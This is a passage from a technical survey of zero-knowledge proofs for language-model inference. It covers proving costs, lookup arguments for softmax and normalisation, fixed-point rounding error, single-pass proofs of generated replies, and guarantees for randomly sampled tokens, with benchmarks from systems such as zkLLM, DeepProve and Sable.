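A prover can reduce its peak memory by splitting the model by layer and proving each layer separately. It then needs memory for only one layer at a time, which for *NanoZK* cuts the peak by a factor equal to the number of layers. The separate proofs have to be linked, or a provider could prove each layer correctly on unrelated inputs. To link them, the prover commits to the values that pass between layers, and each proof shows that its inputs match the previous layer's outputs. The total work doesn't fall, and the verifier has more proofs to check. Even a single layer may be too large. In Wang's tests of *NanoZK*, one layer with a width of only 256 needed more than the 64 GB of memory available.

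Splitting the work does let several machines share it. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepProve* that this reduces the memory each machine needs and raises throughput to 1,855 tokens per minute. Without distribution, their system proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

Recursion deals with the growing number of proofs. The prover makes a new proof that a verifier would accept the existing ones, so the customer only has to check the new one. Merging proofs in pairs, as ZK-DeepSeek does, requires 999 extra proofs for 1,000 pieces.

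How long a merge takes depends on how much work the original verifier does. Checking *Sable*'s 4,096-token proof requires 4.2 million runs of a hash function's basic step, and a recursive proof would have to cover them all. Based on tests of the hashing component, Solberg estimates that it would add about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the main proof's time. The estimate for a first layer of recursion is about 10%, but this comes from a cost model that underestimated the main proof at this length by a factor of 2.45. The circuit for the verifier's field arithmetic doesn't exist yet, and neither do the layers that would add zero knowledge.

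Streaming means loading the weights from the host machine one layer at a time and discarding most of the witness along the way. FlashProve does this with layer-sized segments, as Pogorelec describes, so it can use an 80 GB GPU for a model whose weights would not fit on it.

The prover saves memory this way but repeats some work. The random challenges for the lookups must depend on every commitment, so the prover can't finish one layer's proof before it has committed to the rest. *Sable* first runs forwards through the model, commits to each layer's witness and keeps only the values that pass between layers. It then runs backwards and rebuilds each layer's witness from the saved values, because sumcheck carries claims from the output towards the input. It rebuilds the witness once more to answer the verifier's random checks. Each rebuild takes about 42 milliseconds per layer for 4,096 tokens,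 or about five seconds across both rebuilds and all 64 layers. The last pass also encodes the data again, and takes 11 of the proof's 92.5 seconds.

The fourth approach relies on the design of mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of each layer into many blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called a router chooses a few experts for each token. The prover can leave out the calculations for the other experts, but it has to prove that the router chose correctly. *Sable* commits to a threshold score for each token and shows that exactly the required number of experts meet it, with ties going to the lower-numbered expert. Another sumcheck shows that the weights used in the calculation belong to those experts.

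### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, the total number of parameters determines the storage, the work needed for the one-off commitment and, in systems like *Sable*, most of the work of opening the weights. The number of active parameters, meaning those that a given token uses, determines the number of multiplications in the forward pass and strongly affects how many intermediate values the proof has to cover.

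Solberg tested two models that help separate these effects. Qwen3-32B uses all of its roughly 32 billion weights for every token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, has 30.5 billion weights but uses only 3.3 billion for each token. Proving 4,096 tokens took 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B and 84.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Using about a tenth of the weights per token thus reduced the proving time by only 30%. Solberg attributes this partly to attention and to the commitment, neither of which shrinks when a token uses fewer experts.

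Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts, and each token uses eight. If the router spread 4,096 tokens evenly, every expert would process 256 of them. The proof would still involve all the experts, but it would spread the work of folding each expert's weights over 256 tokens instead of 4,096. Work on the weights is therefore a larger part of the proof, and adding tokens reduces the proving time per token more. Proving four sequences of 4,096 tokens took 2.15 times as long as proving one, compared with 2.74 times for Qwen2.5-32B, the model used for *Sable*'s main results.

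The experts are also narrow. Each of their matrices connects 2,048 values with 768, so there is one input or output value for about every 560 weights. The corresponding matrices of Qwen2.5-32B have one for every 4,320, so the prover handles nearly eight times as many of these values per active weight in the mixture of experts. This could explain much of why, at 4,096 tokens, the mixture of experts takes about nine times as long to prove per active weight and token.

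A large total number of weights doesn't necessarily make a proof slow per active weight. FlashProve's model has about 25 times as many total weights as active ones, compared with nine times for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Yet by Solberg's calculation, *Sable* takes 6 to 11 times as long per active weight and token on Qwen3-30B-A3B as FlashProve does on its own model. FlashProve uses shorter sequences, where attention accounts for less of the work, and proves 24 of them at once.

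In Song's design, the prover's work depends even less on the model's total size because the proof checks only a random sample of the calculations. The prover opens only the blocks of weights used in that sample, so this part of its work grows with the number of blocks opened, not with the size of the whole model. The provider still has to commit to all the weights once, and the proof gives the weaker guarantee that comes with sampling.

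## Why are softmax, normalisation and low-precision numbers costly to prove?

A transformer (the network design behind current language models) takes exponentials and square roots, divides, and rounds between its matrix products. Sumcheck can't prove these steps directly because it works with additions and multiplications in a finite field. The prover has to rewrite each step in those terms, often for billions of intermediate values. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) say in *OpenLLM* that these operations, and fitting real numbers into a finite field, require extra computation and memory and reduce precision.

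### What a finite field lacks

Division in a finite field gives different answers from ordinary division. Modulo 7, 1 divided by 3 is 5, whereas one third rounded to a whole number is 0. Square roots also differ from ordinary ones. Modulo 7, 3 is a square root of 2, and 3 itself has no square root. The exponential function is an infinite sum whose terms eventually become negligible, but no number in a finite field counts as negligible. Rounding and comparison both depend on an order that the field doesn't have.

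A polynomial can still represent any function on a finite field, but its degree may be almost as large as the field, or about two billion for a 31-bit prime. Low-degree polynomials can approximate functions such as the exponential, but only over a narrow range of inputs.

A transformer needs the missing operations in several places:

| Step | Calculation | Missing operations |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1 | exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ) | Exponential, division |
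| RMSNorm, which keeps values at a stable size | x / √(mean of x² + ε) | Square root, division |
| Swish, part of many activation functions | z / (1 + exp(−z)) | Exponential, division |
| Rescaling of integers after a multiplication | round(x / 65,536) | Division, rounding |
| Greedy choice of a token | largest score | Comparison |

Softmax usually takes the most work for long texts. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, which are copies of the attention step that run side by side. If the software compares every pair of tokens, a text of 2,048 tokens produces about 4.3 billion scores for softmax to process.

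### Lookup arguments

With a lookup argument, the prover shows that each input-output pair is in a table that both parties know, so it doesn't have to compute the function inside the proof.

Take a table with the entries 0, 1, 2 and 3, and suppose the prover's secret list is 1, 3, 1, 2. The prover counts how often each table entry appears in the list, which gives 0, 2, 1 and 1, and commits to the list and the counts. The verifier then sends a random number β, and the prover shows that

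1/(β+1) + 1/(β+3) + 1/(β+1) + 1/(β+2) = 0/β + 2/(β+1) + 1/(β+2) + 1/(β+3).

Field division works here because each fraction only has to give 1 when multiplied by its denominator. Modulo 11 and with β = 2, 1/3 is 4, 1/5 is 9 and 1/4 is 3, so both sides equal 20, which is 9 modulo 11. If the prover's list had a 5 in place of the 3, the left side would contain 1/7, which is 8, and its total would be 8 instead of 9. A prover could choose false counts that make the two sides agree at β = 2, but it has to commit to the counts before it learns β.

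For a list S and a table T with counts m, the general identity is

Σ 1/(X + Sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X + Tⱼ).

Cryptographers call this the logarithmic-derivative form. If every list value is in the table, the product of the terms X + Sᵢ equals the product of the terms X + Tⱼ, each repeated mⱼ times. Taking the derivative of the logarithm turns both products into sums of fractions, which sumcheck can prove efficiently. If a value is missing from the table, the two sides agree at fewer points than there are entries in the list and table together, so a random β from a large field almost always reveals the error.

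For a function lookup, the verifier sends another random number α, which is used to combine each input-output pair (x, y) into the single number x + αy. For instance, a table of 100 × exp(−x) contains the pair (1, 37), which becomes 1 + 37α. A prover that claims (1, 40) gets 1 + 40α, which is unlikely to match any table entry.

The prover has to compute one fraction for every list value and one for every table row, so the table can't be too long.

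### Splitting inputs into digits

A table for 32-bit inputs has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) rows. If each field element takes 32 bytes, the inputs and outputs fill 275 GB. The prover also needs a count and a fraction for every row, which brings the total to 550 GB, nearly seven times the memory of an 80 GB GPU. For 64-bit inputs, the table would have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows, which no computer could store.

Digit decomposition solves this by writing the input in a smaller base. In base 65,536, a 32-bit number has two digits, and 70,000 is 1 × 65,536 + 4,464. Suppose 70,000 represents 70,000/65,536, or about 1.068, and the model must compute exp(−1.068). Since exp(−a − b) = exp(−a) × exp(−b), the prover can look up each digit separately. One table gives exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 for the high digit, and another gives exp(−4,464/65,536) ≈ 0.934 for the low digit. The product of these rounded values is 0.34371, and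 the correct value is 0.34366.

The proof checks that the digits add up to the input, that both lookups are valid and that the product is right. The single table has about 33,000 times as many rows as the two tables, which have 131,072 in total, but each input now takes two lookups and a multiplication. Four 8-bit digits would need only 1,024 rows but would take four lookups and add more rounding error.

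The tables also stop the prover from using an oversized digit, such as writing 70,000 as 0 × 65,536 + 70,000. Small fields need a further check because 70,000 and 70,000 + p are the same field element modulo a 31-bit prime p. Both fit into two 16-bit digits, so a dishonest prover could use the digits of the wrong one.

Rounding relies on the same kind of range check. To prove that 26/7 rounds to 4, the prover supplies the 4 and the remainder −2. The proof checks that 26 = 7 × 4 − 2 and that the remainder lies between −3 and 3. For a division by 65,536, the proof checks the remainder against a table of allowed values.

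### How zkLLM proves attention

In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) applied these methods to language models with up to 13 billion weights. They describe their system as the first zero-knowledge proof designed specifically for such models. Its lookup argument, tlookup, uses sumcheck to prove the logarithmic-derivative identity. Tlookup can process many values at once on a GPU, whereas earlier lookup arguments in this field processed them largely in sequence.

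Softmax needs more than a lookup because each output depends on every score in its row. A direct table would need an entry for every possible combination of scores, and even two 16-bit scores have 4.3 billion combinations. zkAttn, a part of the system, avoids needing such a table by rearranging the formula.

Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the softmax outputs unchanged. zkAttn subtracts ẑ = ln(Σ exp(zⱼ)), so each output is exp(zᵢ − ẑ) and needs no division. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, ẑ is about 2.408, and the outputs are exp(−0.408) ≈ 0.665, exp(−1.408) ≈ 0.245 and exp(−2.408) ≈ 0.090, the same as the ordinary formula gives.

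Proving the logarithm would be difficult, so the prover computes ẑ with ordinary software and the proof checks only that the outputs add up to 1. This is enough because only one value of ẑ gives that total. If the prover used 2.5 instead, the outputs would add up to 0.91.

The exponentials remain, but each now has a single input that is never positive. zkLLM multiplies real numbers by 2¹⁶ to turn them into integers. An attention score comes from a product of four such integers (an input and a weight for each of two tokens), so its scale is 2⁶⁴. zkAttn splits the score into five 16-bit digits. The lowest three digits together represent less than 1/65,536, so their exponentials are practically 1 and the proof only checks their range. The other two are looked up in tables, like the digits of 70,000. A single table for the whole score would need 2⁸⁰ rows, and a method based on binary digits would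 have to check 80 digits.

Because the tables hold rounded values, the outputs rarely add up to exactly 1, and the proof has to allow a margin. Sun and colleagues report a total error of about 0.01 in the output, which they compare to the rounding error of the half-precision numbers that language models commonly use. The margin lets a dishonest prover choose from a narrow range of outputs. In the example, if the margin is 1%, any ẑ between about 2.398 and 2.418 passes.

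zkLLM reuses zkAttn for activation functions, since the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the first softmax output for the scores z and 0. An inverse square root doesn't split into digits as an exponential does. For normalisation, the prover therefore first shortens the number by rounding, using one lookup, and then finds its inverse square root with another.

### Results and a disputed claim

Sun and colleagues tested zkLLM on texts of 2,048 tokens, using an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory. OPT and Llama 2 are families of open models from Meta.

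| Model | Commitment time | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 11.8 s | 73.9 s | 141 kB | 0.34 s | 1.9 GB |
| OPT-1.3B | 127 s | 221 s | 147 kB | 0.90 s | 3.7 GB |
| OPT-13B | 1,270 s | 713 s | 160 kB | 3.71 s | 22.9 GB |
| Llama-2-7B | 531 s | 620 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s | 15.5 GB |
| Llama-2-13B | 986 s | 803 s | 188 kB | 3.95 s | 23.1 GB |

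OPT-13B has about 100 times as many weights as OPT-125M. Committing to the larger model took about 100 times as long, but proving took less than ten times as long. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to larger matrices making better use of the GPU. They also estimate that their system is about 50 times faster than an earlier one, zkML. zkML ran out of memory beyond 1.5 billion weights, so its times for larger models are extrapolations.

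In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) ran the public zkLLM code on Llama-2-7B with an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. They report 388.3 seconds to prove, a 183 kB proof and 2.36 seconds to verify. Only the proving time is clearly a new measurement. They took the proof size from the 2024 zkLLM paper, and the verification time matches that paper's exactly despite the different hardware. The proving time is 37% shorter than the original 620 seconds, but they don't give the number of tokens. They tested their own method on matrices with 64 rows, which suggests 64 tokens, so a shorter text could explain the difference.

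In the 2024 zkLLM paper, Sun and colleagues give methods for matrix products, activation functions and normalisation as well as attention. They also explain how to link these from the output back to the prompt, and present their timings as covering the entire inference process. Gailly and colleagues, who built the competing system DeepProve, are therefore wrong about the 2024 paper when they say that zkLLM "focuses exclusively on specific components of the inference pipeline, such as Softmax".

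The objection applies more to the software. According to the notes published with the *zkLLM* code, the original version mainly measured the overhead of each component. The later demonstration proves one layer at a time, running the prover's and verifier's work side by side, and its example commands omit the final step that scores the vocabulary. The published totals may therefore be sums of separate measurements, although Sun and colleagues don't describe them that way.

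zkLLM also covers one pass over a given text and offers no method for proving how the model chose each token of a reply. DeepProve does include this step. Its documentation, from Gailly and colleagues, describes a proof that runs from the input tokens to the choice of the highest-scoring next token.

### Fixed-point models and their errors

Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which store a few significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. To add two of them, a computer compares the exponents, shifts one of the numbers and rounds the result. Applying the 8,192-by-8,192 layer from the previous section to 1,024 tokens takes 69 billion multiplications. A proof that followed floating-point arithmetic exactly could need a rounding check for nearly every one. With integers, the prover can add up each dot product exactly and round only the result, for 8.4 million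 roundings in total.

Provers therefore usually work with a fixed-point version of the model, in which every number is an integer with an agreed scale. At a scale of 65,536, 0.7 becomes 45,875 and 0.3 becomes 19,661. Their product is 901,948,375, but its scale is 65,536², so it must be divided by 65,536 and rounded. The result is 13,763, which stands for 0.210007 instead of 0.21.

The low-precision formats that providers use to save money don't remove this work. Popular methods store weights in a few bits but still use floating-point numbers for intermediate calculations. Sun and colleagues couldn't apply these methods directly, and used 16-bit integers to preserve accuracy.

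If an integer grows too large for the field, it wraps around, and the proof can pass even though the result is wrong. For example, a designer working modulo 101 might use the elements 0 to 50 for the integers 0 to 50, and the elements 51 to 100 for −50 to −1. The product 8 × 7 = 56 would then stand for −45, and a proof that the field arithmetic is correct would still pass. The designer therefore has to bound every result in advance. A dot product of two lists of 4,096 signed 8-bit integers is at most about 67 million in size, which fits in a 31-bit field. With 16-bit integers it could exceed four trillion, which does not fit. zkLLM avoids the problem by using a field of about 254 bits, which makes each field operation slower.

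Rounding errors also build up from layer to layer, and they depend on the order of operations. If halves are rounded up, multiplying 5 by 0.5 gives 3, and multiplying that 3 by 0.5 gives 2. Multiplying 5 by 0.25 in one step gives 1.25, which rounds to 1. Both parties therefore have to agree on every rounding step as well as on the weights.

Splitting a number into more digits adds further error, because each table holds rounded values. For zkAttn, Sun and colleagues show that the error bound grows in proportion to

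d × (n/θ)^(1/(d+1)),

where n is the number of scores in a row, θ is the scale of the outputs and d is the number of digits that need a full exponential table. With n = 2,048 and θ = 2³², this expression is about 0.0007 for one digit, 0.016 for two and 0.2 for four. A designer who shrinks the tables to save memory can thus lose a lot of precision.

Researchers usually measure the effect on the model with perplexity, which is based on the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next in a test text. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. In zkLLM, the integer version raised the perplexity of OPT-125M from 26.56 to 26.65, that of Llama-2-7B from 7.036 to 7.049 and that of Llama-2-13B from 6.520 to 6.528. *NanoZK* uses 16-bit tables for softmax, activation functions and normalisation, and Wang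 reports that they changed perplexity by less than 0.0001, the limit of what the test could measure.

These losses are small, so a well-designed integer model can predict text about as well as the original. But perplexity is an average, and the two versions may still choose different tokens for a particular prompt.

### Changing the model to suit the proof

A developer could avoid most of the lookups by building a model mainly from additions and multiplications. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove parts of such a model. Its design, called the Homomorphic–Nonhomomorphic Decomposition (HND) Transformer, separates a large polynomial "backbone" from a small network that supplies correction values.

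The backbone replaces the activation function with a quadratic, az² + bz. To compute an attention weight without exponentials, the model scales the two lists of numbers that represent a pair of tokens and multiplies them together. Softmax needs an exponential for every pair of tokens in every head, whereas the HND design needs only two scaling factors per token and head, plus two per token for normalisation. With eight heads, this comes to 18 scaling factors per token in each layer.

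The proof takes these correction values as given. For the values 3 and 4, the mean square is 12.5, so the correct normalisation factor is 1/√12.5, or about 0.283. If the public table listed 0.5 instead, the backbone proof would still pass. A prover could rule out this error by showing that the factor squared, times 12.5, is close to 1, which takes a few multiplications and a range check. Liang and colleagues instead suggest that a separate party could recompute the corrections, but their experiment imports the values from the original networks without checking them. The proof also doesn't cover converting tokens into numbers at the start or scoring and choosing tokens at the end.

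Rounding remains a problem even in a polynomial model. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, every rounded result and remainder is made public, and a second party, the worker, checks them all. One block of a small model, HND-32M, has 259,728 public integers, or about 2 MB. The prover then doesn't have to prove the roundings cryptographically, but the customer has to trust that the prover and the worker aren't colluding. The protocol also exposes the model's intermediate values and doesn't try to keep the model or the input confidential, so in its present form it is unsuitable for a company that wants to keep its weights secret.

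A developer who took this approach would have to design the architecture for proofs and train the model with it, since replacing softmax in a finished model changes its outputs. Training would also have to keep values within a safe range. For an input of 100, the common activation function GELU returns about 100, while the quadratic 0.25z² + 0.5z returns 2,550, and several such layers in a row could cause an overflow. The developer would have to fix the number format, rounding rule and order of operations before committing to the weights. Any loss of quality from the new architecture would affect all customers, including those who never ask for a proof. Lookups require more work from the prover, but they let the developer keep softmax and the rest of the existing design.

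## What does generating text one token at a time add to the cost?

The last two sections gave the cost of proving one forward pass over a given text. A reply takes one pass per token, and each pass depends on the earlier ones, so a proof of a 1,000-token reply has to cover 1,000 linked passes. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes this difficulty for models that write code. The prover would have to prove every pass in order and show that each one used the tokens chosen before it.

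### Proving every pass

Suppose the prompt is a single token and the reply has 1,000. The first pass processes one token, the second processes two, and the last processes 1,000. A prover that proves each pass from scratch must cover 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 token positions. In general, a prompt of P tokens and a reply of G tokens require GP + G(G − 1)/2 positions. With a 4,000-token prompt, the same reply requires about 4.5 million.

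When providers generate text, they avoid this repetition by caching each token's keys and values, which are lists of numbers that later tokens use during attention. A token's key determines how much weight a later token gives it, and its value is the information it contributes. Neither changes as the text grows, so the model can reuse the cached numbers and process only the newest token in each pass. The cache for Qwen2.5-32B holds 131,072 numbers per token, because each of the model's 64 layers has eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each.

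An arithmetic circuit has no memory, so the proof also has to show that the keys and values each pass reads from the cache are the ones earlier passes wrote. Otherwise, a provider could manipulate the reply by computing each pass correctly on false keys and values.

In one general method for proving memory accesses, every write creates a record of the address, the value and the time. Every read uses up the latest record for its address and creates a new one with the same value and a later time. Suppose the software writes 9 to address 4 at time 1, creating the record (4, 9, 1). An honest read at time 2 uses up that record and creates (4, 9, 2). A prover that claims to have read 8 would have to use up (4, 8, 1), which no write created. At the end, the records created must match those used up or left over, and the proof tests this at a random point, much as a lookup argument does. It also checks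 that each read uses a record from an earlier time.

Each read therefore requires two records and a comparison. In the 1,000-token example, the passes write 131 million numbers to the cache and read 65.6 billion. Even if each key or value is treated as one item, there are still about 513 million reads to check. A circuit could instead connect each read directly to the right write, but those connections would work for only one combination of prompt and reply lengths.

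Making a separate proof for each pass also repeats work that proving many tokens together would share, because the prover has to work through the weights again for each token. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved one pass of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds with a 101 KB proof. At 25 seconds each, 1,000 such proofs would take nearly seven hours and fill 101 MB, even if proving time didn't grow with the length of the text.

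### One pass over the finished text

A prover that waits until the reply is complete can avoid nearly all of this. It proves a single forward pass over the prompt and reply together, as if the whole text were a prompt. The reply's last token is never an input, so the pass covers P + G − 1 positions, or 1,000 in the 1,000-token example.

| Method | Token positions | Pairs of tokens compared, per attention head | Cache reads to prove |
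|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass from scratch | 500,500 | 167 million | No |
| Every pass, with a cache | 1,000 | 500,500 | Yes |
| One pass over the finished text | 1,000 | 500,500 | No |

The shortcut works because of causal masking, which gives every later token an attention weight of zero. In the text "The cat sat down", the scores after "cat" depend only on "The" and "cat", so they are the same whether the text stops there or continues. The rest of the network processes each position separately, so one pass over all four words produces the same scores as four passes that each cover one more word than the last. The proof then checks that each token of the reply follows from the scores at the previous position.

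It may look circular to use the reply as an input to its own proof. But suppose a dishonest provider changes the reply, and consider the first token that differs from the honest version. Everything before it is unchanged, so the scores at that point are also unchanged, and greedy decoding still picks the honest token. The altered token fails the check. With greedy decoding and a fixed rule for ties, only one reply of a given length can pass. (Random sampling needs an additional check, which the next section covers.)

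Checking each chosen token against every alternative takes little work compared with the rest of the proof. Qwen2.5-32B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so a 1,000-token reply would need about 152 million comparisons. *Sable*'s proof for 4,096 tokens makes 108 billion lookups.

The argument can fail if rounding lets later tokens affect earlier scores. If the software chooses one scale for the whole text based on the largest intermediate value, an unusually large value at token 900 would make the rounding coarser at token 10 and could change the scores there. *Sable* avoids this by choosing a scale for each position. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a proof system for AI agents, uses scales that depend on the weights and not on the input.

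The proof also has to cover the decision to stop. Without a stopping rule, a provider could cut off a reply and still have a valid proof, because every remaining token follows correctly from the scores before it. For example, the provider could shorten "This is safe unless you take aspirin" to "This is safe". Solberg therefore requires the reply to end with a stop token or at the agreed maximum length, and to contain no earlier stop token.

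People who check a model by rerunning it can use the same shortcut. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking inference on decentralised networks, verifiers process the finished text in one prefill pass, which takes a small fraction of the work of generating it again.

### DeepProve

Gailly and colleagues applied this idea in DeepProve, which they published at the security conference CCS in 2026. DeepProve certifies that the output sequence is correct without encoding the loop that generated it. They argue that encoding the loop would require either a circuit that grows with the square of the sequence length or a computationally demanding model of memory. According to its *engineering updates*, Lagrange, the company behind the system, started with 10-token runs of GPT-2 and later reached the full 1,024 tokens on the same hardware.

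DeepProve uses sumcheck and lookup arguments to prove all the operations in GPT-2 and Gemma 3. GPT-2 uses ordinary multi-head attention and layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a list of numbers before rescaling them. Gemma 3 instead uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, and RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. It also uses rotary positional embeddings, which mark a token's place in the text by rotating pairs of numbers. The angle depends only on the position, so the sines and cosines can be public constants, and each rotation takes a few multiplications, additions and roundings.

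The system chooses the next token by greedy decoding. Gailly and colleagues report the following results in the software's documentation, for a server with 24 processor cores and 504 GB of memory. The last row comes from their later paper.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time for 512 tokens | 7.6 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Proof size | 10.7 MiB | 27 MiB |
| Verification time | 1.3 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
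| Tokens per minute, documentation | 67 | 27 |
| Tokens per minute, paper | 174 | 86 |

Verification in the paper takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At the paper's proving rates, proving a 1,000-token text would take about six minutes for GPT-2 and twelve for Gemma 3. The distributed version, at 1,855 tokens per minute, would take about 32 seconds. If that rate is for GPT-2, the distributed version is roughly eleven times faster.

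These are small models by current standards. The smallest version of GPT-2, which researchers in this field commonly use, has 124 million weights. The documentation doesn't give a size for Gemma 3, which Google released in versions from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Gemma 3's proving time is only 2.5 times that of GPT-2, which suggests it was one of the smaller versions.

The throughput figures count every token in the sequence, including the prompt. If 412 of the 512 tokens were the prompt, the GPT-2 proof in the table would still take 7.6 minutes but would cover only 100 tokens of reply, or 13 per minute. This makes a big difference when the prompt includes a long document and the answer is short.

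Gailly and colleagues also report that rounding GPT-2 to 12-bit numbers leaves its outputs with a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% to the original outputs. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Like perplexity, it doesn't show whether the model still chooses the same tokens.

The DeepProve paper describes its system as the first to efficiently verify inference for all the tokens of a reply. However, *zkAgent*, which proves whole texts in the same way, appeared on the Cryptology ePrint Archive almost four months earlier. Vendors use similar methods. Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes a compiler, zkPyTorch, that covers several generated tokens with one proof instead of proving each separately.

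The single pass saves a lot of time, but it is hard to say exactly how much. Wang and colleagues used *zkAgent* to prove a 512-token GPT-2 text at 0.40 seconds per token, which they report is 767 times faster than *zkGPT*. That ratio implies about 307 seconds per token for *zkGPT*, more than twelve times what Qu and colleagues report for a whole pass. Longer texts or different hardware might explain the gap. DeepProve's documentation lists *zkGPT* at about 0.05 tokens per second, or 20 seconds per token, which would reduce the advantage of *zkAgent* to about 50 times.

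### The length of the text still matters

Proving one pass over a text still requires proving all the attention between its tokens, and the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length. Qwen2.5-32B has 40 attention heads in each of its 64 layers, or 2,560 in total.

| Tokens in one sequence | Pairs per head | Pairs in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 21 billion |
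| 16,384 | 134 million | 344 billion |
| 262,144 | 34 billion | 88 trillion |

According to Solberg, every pair adds one committed value, one lookup and two terms in the equations that *Sable* checks. By this count, attention weights make up about 26% of the intermediate values that the prover commits to for 4,096 tokens, and 57% for 16,384. At 262,144 tokens, they would make up nearly all of them.

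The Attestable prover shows a similar effect. On one H100 GPU, noze reports, it handles 77 tokens per second for four sequences of 4,000 tokens but only 53 for a single sequence of 16,000. The longer sequence takes about 45% more time for the same number of tokens, compared with 57% for *Sable*. Attestable can handle at most 16,000 tokens, one sixteenth of the limit for Gemma 4 31B, the model in its case study.

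Memory and proof size also increase, though more slowly than the number of pairs. When Solberg lengthened a single sequence from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, *Sable*'s peak GPU memory rose from 36.8 to 71.8 GiB and its host memory use from 101 to 175 GiB. The proof grew from 134.8 to 345.7 MiB, and verification time on one processor core rose from 19 to 40 seconds.

A prover could split a long text into segments and prove them one at a time. Each segment would need the keys and values of all earlier ones, so the prover would have to commit to these and show that the next proof uses the same numbers. This would bring back part of the cache problem, with one such check per segment instead of per token. Splitting the text would lower peak memory but leave the number of token pairs the same.

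Changing the model helps more. Some models use sliding-window attention in most layers, so each token attends only to a fixed number of recent ones. With a window of 1,024 tokens, a text of 16,384 tokens has about 16 million pairs per head instead of 134 million, or 88% fewer. Solberg mentions this kind of attention as a way to remove most pairs. The developer has to choose it before training, and the number of pairs still grows quadratically in the layers that use full attention.

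### Waiting for the proof

A prover that uses the single pass can't finish until the reply is complete, so the customer receives the text first and the proof later. FlashProve also works this way. In Solberg's main test, the server processed a prompt of about 4,080 tokens and generated 16 more in 1.86 seconds. The proof took 92.5 seconds.

That test makes proving look especially slow relative to generation because it generated so few tokens. Proving time depends on the total length of the text and hardly at all on how much of it is the reply, whereas generating a token takes much longer than reading one from the prompt. Solberg's server takes 37.4 milliseconds per new token when it handles one request at a time, so a 1,000-token reply to a 3,097-token prompt would take around 38 seconds. A proof covering the same 4,096 positions would still take about 92.5 seconds, which is 2.4 times as long,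 compared with 50 times in the test.

The ratio is lower because producing tokens one by one slows down the server much more than it slows down a prover that starts afterwards, but the proof still takes a lot of computation. Generating one reply at a time wastes most of the GPU's capacity, and providers normally serve many customers together. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's server generates 428.5 tokens per second in total. The 1,000-token reply and its prompt then use a little over three seconds of GPU time, and the proof takes about 28 times as much.

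Reasoning models make the texts longer because they may write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before a short answer, and all of those tokens are inputs to the answer. A proof of a 300-token answer after 16,000 tokens of reasoning has to cover about 16,300 positions plus the prompt. *Sable* took 398 seconds for a text of roughly that length.

Many providers also hide the reasoning from customers. *Sable* can't prove replies with hidden reasoning, because its verifier needs the full sequence, including any instructions the provider added to the prompt. A zero-knowledge proof could keep the reasoning in the witness and show only that some sequence of valid tokens led to the answer. The customer would still need a guarantee about length, since Song lists cutting the reasoning budget as one way for a provider to save money. If the provider ends the reasoning early by inserting a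 token the model didn't choose, the token check fails unless the agreed rules allow such insertions. The rules would have to state when the provider may insert one.

The delay matters most for agents, which use a model's output to take actions such as running code or sending payments. *zkAgent* proves an entire agent run in one pass, including the results from the agent's tools. The model didn't generate those results, so checking them against its scores would make no sense. Wang and colleagues instead attach separate proofs that the data came from a particular website over an encrypted connection, or that a program ran correctly. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds, and verifying it took 0.28 seconds.

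A proof made after the run can help with an audit, but it can't stop a payment the agent has already made. To prevent such a payment, an operator could require a proof before every action. Suppose an agent takes ten steps that add 500 tokens each. One proof at the end covers 5,000 token positions. Proving the whole text before each action covers 500 + 1,000 + … + 5,000 = 27,500 positions, and the agent has to wait ten times. If only the sixth action is irreversible, the operator could require one proof before that action and another at the end. Those two would cover 3,000 + 5,000 = 8,000 positions, and the agent would have to wait only once during the run.

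## What can a proof say about a randomly sampled token?

With greedy decoding, only one reply can pass a proof, but chat services usually sample their tokens at random. Take four candidate tokens, A, B, C and D, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 64.4%, 23.7%, 8.7% and 3.2%. Two honest runs produce the same token with probability 0.644² + 0.237² + 0.087² + 0.032², or about 48%. If every position had these probabilities, the runs would match on ten tokens in a row less than one time in a thousand.

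In real text, the model assigns many tokens a probability close to 1, so honest runs usually match for longer. But once they differ at one token, the rest of the text tends to differ too. A customer who repeats a prompt and gets a different reply therefore learns almost nothing about which model was used.

The forward pass involves no randomness, so the prover can prove the scores as before. What the proof shows about the reply depends on how it connects each token to those scores.

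### Four statements of increasing strength

A proof could make any of these statements about a reply. Each one includes those above it.

| Statement | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|
| Correct scores: the committed model gives these scores at every position in the text | Send any text it likes |
| Allowed token: the sampling rule permits every token | Choose freely among the permitted tokens |
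| Seeded token: every token follows from the scores and a stated random seed | Try many seeds and send the reply it prefers |
| Fair seed: the provider could not influence the seed | Refuse to answer |

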